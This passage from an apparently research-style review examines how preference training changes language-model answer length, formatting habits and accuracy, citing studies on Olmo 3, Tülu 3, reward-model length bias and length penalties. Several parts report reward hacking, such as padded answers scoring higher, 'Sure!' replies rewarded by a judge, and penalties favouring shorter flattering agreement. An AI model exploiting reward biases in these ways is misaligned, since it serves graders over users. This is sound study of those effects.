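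| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFEval, explicit instructions | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench, less familiar explicit instructions | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| PopQA, one-fact questions | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat, adjusted for length | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO raised the score on competition maths by 15 points and on one-fact questions by five. Accuracy on one-fact questions depends largely on what the model learned in pretraining, which leaves preference training less to improve. The uneven gains might well make a user feel that preference training had made the model do well only on hard tasks. The maths problems are hard without being long or detailed, so the gain doesn't show that a detailed prompt brings out more ability than a short one. The final training stage, which relied mainly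 on checkable answers, added more than twice as much to the maths score as DPO did.

IFEval and IFBench are closer to the complex requests in the hypothesis, because their prompts state requirements that a program can check. If judges taught Olmo 3 to meet requirements by checking answers against a detailed prompt, the mechanism considered earlier, DPO should have raised these scores in all its versions. DPO changed IFEval scores by between −2.0 and +0.3 points across the four models (Think and Instruct, each in two sizes). On IFBench, both Instruct models improved and both Think models got worse. The final stage raised both scores in all four models, with the largest gains in Think. However, few of Olmo's preference pairs came from a judge comparing answers with a list of requirements, so the mechanism could still operate in models trained on other preference data.

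The final stage also lowered the score on one-fact questions, from 28.5 to 25.0 in the large Instruct model and from 20.7 to 14.1 in the small one. If later training is making models worse at simple questions, the loss in these two models came after DPO.

Preference training can add ability as well as change style, at least on reasoning tests. An early 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.3 on a set of mostly reasoning tests. Its average fell to 64.5 when the developers continued SFT on the preferred answers alone, but rose to 72.9 when they instead used DPO to contrast those answers with the weaker model's.

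### Format habits that begin before preference training

Headings, lists and stock phrases such as "Great question!" are also part of over-elaboration. Qiu and colleagues traced them through the training of two open models, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, using 263 open-ended prompts. They conclude that each model's habits emerge during SFT and that later stages reshape them unevenly. From SFT to the final stage, the two models became more alike in how densely they used lists, but they differed more often in their use of headings and of stock openings and closings. The content of their responses became more similar, mostly during DPO.

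This supports the alternative explanation that models copy much of their layout from the example answers in SFT. The growing mismatches also suggest that preference training doesn't impose one format on every model, but mismatches can grow even when two models change in exactly the same way. The measure counts how often one of two answers has a heading and the other does not. If both models use headings in 10% of their answers, a random pair of answers will differ 18% of the time. If both increase to 50%, a random pair will differ 50% of the time.

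The study reports how far apart the models are, but not the average length of their answers at each stage. It also used only open-ended prompts, so we can infer little from it about one-fact questions.

### The length bias of current reward models

If reward models no longer favour long answers, preference training should no longer lengthen answers in the way researchers described in 2023. Fein and colleagues had five reward models score correct and wrong maths answers, and found a bias towards long answers in only one. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer higher.

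| Reward model | Correct answer at normal length | Correct answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The researchers estimated the direction in the older model's internal activity that separates padded answers from normal ones, and removed it. The model's accuracy on padded answers then fell to 46.6%, about chance. The same operation improved the newer models' accuracy on padded answers, most of all that of the Allen Institute's model, which rose from 56.2% to 75.5%.

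The test may exaggerate the newer models' bias against long answers, because a small Llama model wrote the padding and could have introduced mistakes that deserved a lower score. The test also used only school maths.

On a broader set of prompts, the Skywork Llama model's scores still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.27, but that figure pools answers to different prompts. A reward model can score essays above one-line replies in general and still give the higher score to the shorter of two answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning responds to differences between answers to the same prompt, since the chat model can change its answer but not the prompt. When Fein and colleagues compared answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the absolute correlation between length and score averaged only 0.10 across the five models. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues made the same kind of comparison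 on other datasets and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72.

So the bias looks much weaker in recent public reward models than in early ones. Commercial developers may use reward models with different faults, and many now use chat models as graders. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training with such graders on legal and financial questions. Average answer length grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit, whichever model did the grading. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers hit the limit. The training had no effective penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the researchers can't tell how much of the added text was useful. In another of their runs, average length fell from 808 tokens to about one.

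Training on checkable answers can also shorten responses. In *DeReason* (2026), it made a model that had already been through SFT uniformly less verbose. When the same training started from the base model, answers to some questions grew longer, while others shrank below 500 tokens.

### Corrections and their side effects

Some corrections for length make answers too short. Lu and colleagues also tested SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages over an answer's tokens instead of summing over them. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, it produced answers of 15 tokens on average, compared with 250 for ordinary DPO. Where the preferred answer in the data was "I'll give you the links", the model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time. A preference-trained model can therefore fail simple requests by doing too little, and a model acting as judge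 may reward it for that.

A correction that treats every prompt alike can also damage complex answers. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that the developers of the Ling models tried adding a length term to DPO, but ordinary DPO did better, particularly on maths and coding. They suspect that hard problems need long solutions and that the length term weakened the training signal from them. If so, developers who care most about difficult tasks have a reason to tolerate some verbosity on easy ones. This trade-off would produce the pattern in the hypothesis even if nobody preferred long answers to simple questions.

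Penalizing length can harm answers to simple questions too. The table shows how large the side effects were in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues described earlier, which used the Skywork Llama reward model. The highest penalty took 8 points off the reward for every 100 tokens, and the researchers ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
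| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Most TriviaQA questions have a one-fact answer, so they are simple prompts in the sense used here. Preference training with a current reward model did not measurably reduce accuracy on these questions, but adding the penalty meant to shorten answers lowered it by 15 points. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

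Confidence plausibly rose because dropping hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" increases reward in two ways. It shortens the response, and it removes phrases that reward models tend to score lower. The reason accuracy fell is less clear, but the model may have had less room to work towards the answer before stating it.

A penalty on length could also favour flattery. The researchers examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. In the training runs, however, agreement with users did not change significantly.

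Developers can easily miss such effects, because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, and training then moves the chat model towards answers outside that collection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed collection can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses four starting models that match on every such score but turn out differently after training. They recommend training a model, or at least picking the highest-scoring of many sampled answers, and then checking the result for length, confidence and agreement with the user. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

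A better correction would depend on the prompt, because the right length, n in the earlier reward formula, is small for a question about a capital city and large for a specification. In 2025, Bu and colleagues pursued this idea with reward models that learn how long an answer each query needs. In principle, such a reward could discourage a paragraph about Sydney and Melbourne without shortening a proof. According to Fein and colleagues, Bu and colleagues also found that existing ways of separating length from quality often overcorrect. But Lamparth and colleagues count the 2025 work among five in which quality fell in at least one reported setting, so learning the right length for each query has not solved the problem.

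### Simple and complex prompts before and after training

The results above show that preference training can change response length, often increasing it, but not that the effect is larger on simple prompts. No study seems to have measured responses to simple and complex prompts separately before and after this training.

The closest work is perhaps *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), which compares DPO training on easy and hard prompts. It counts a prompt as hard if the model's own sampled answers to it get low rewards on average, and finds that hard prompts contribute little to the benefit of training. But it varies the training prompts, whereas the hypothesis is about how the trained model responds to different prompts from users. It also measures the quality of the answers, not how much longer they are than necessary.

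The public SFT and DPO versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 would allow a direct test. Researchers could give both versions the YapBench prompts and a second set of prompts that need a page or more, then measure the surplus on each set. If Claim 4 is right, DPO will add surplus to the short answers. If it adds as many words to the long answers, a uniform bias toward length would be enough to explain the complaints. Olmo 3's developers deliberately limited length during DPO, so Tülu 3 or a version of Olmo trained without the limit would be a fairer test.

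Testing the second half of claim 4 requires giving both versions the same tasks in a terse and a detailed form. Suppose the SFT version solves 30% of the tasks from terse prompts and 45% from detailed ones. If the DPO version solves 45% and 60%, preference training has improved the model but left the gap at 15 points. If it solves 35% and 65%, the gap has doubled, as the hypothesis predicts. The detailed prompts would add the same information for both versions, so the extra 15 points would have to come from how the DPO version used it.
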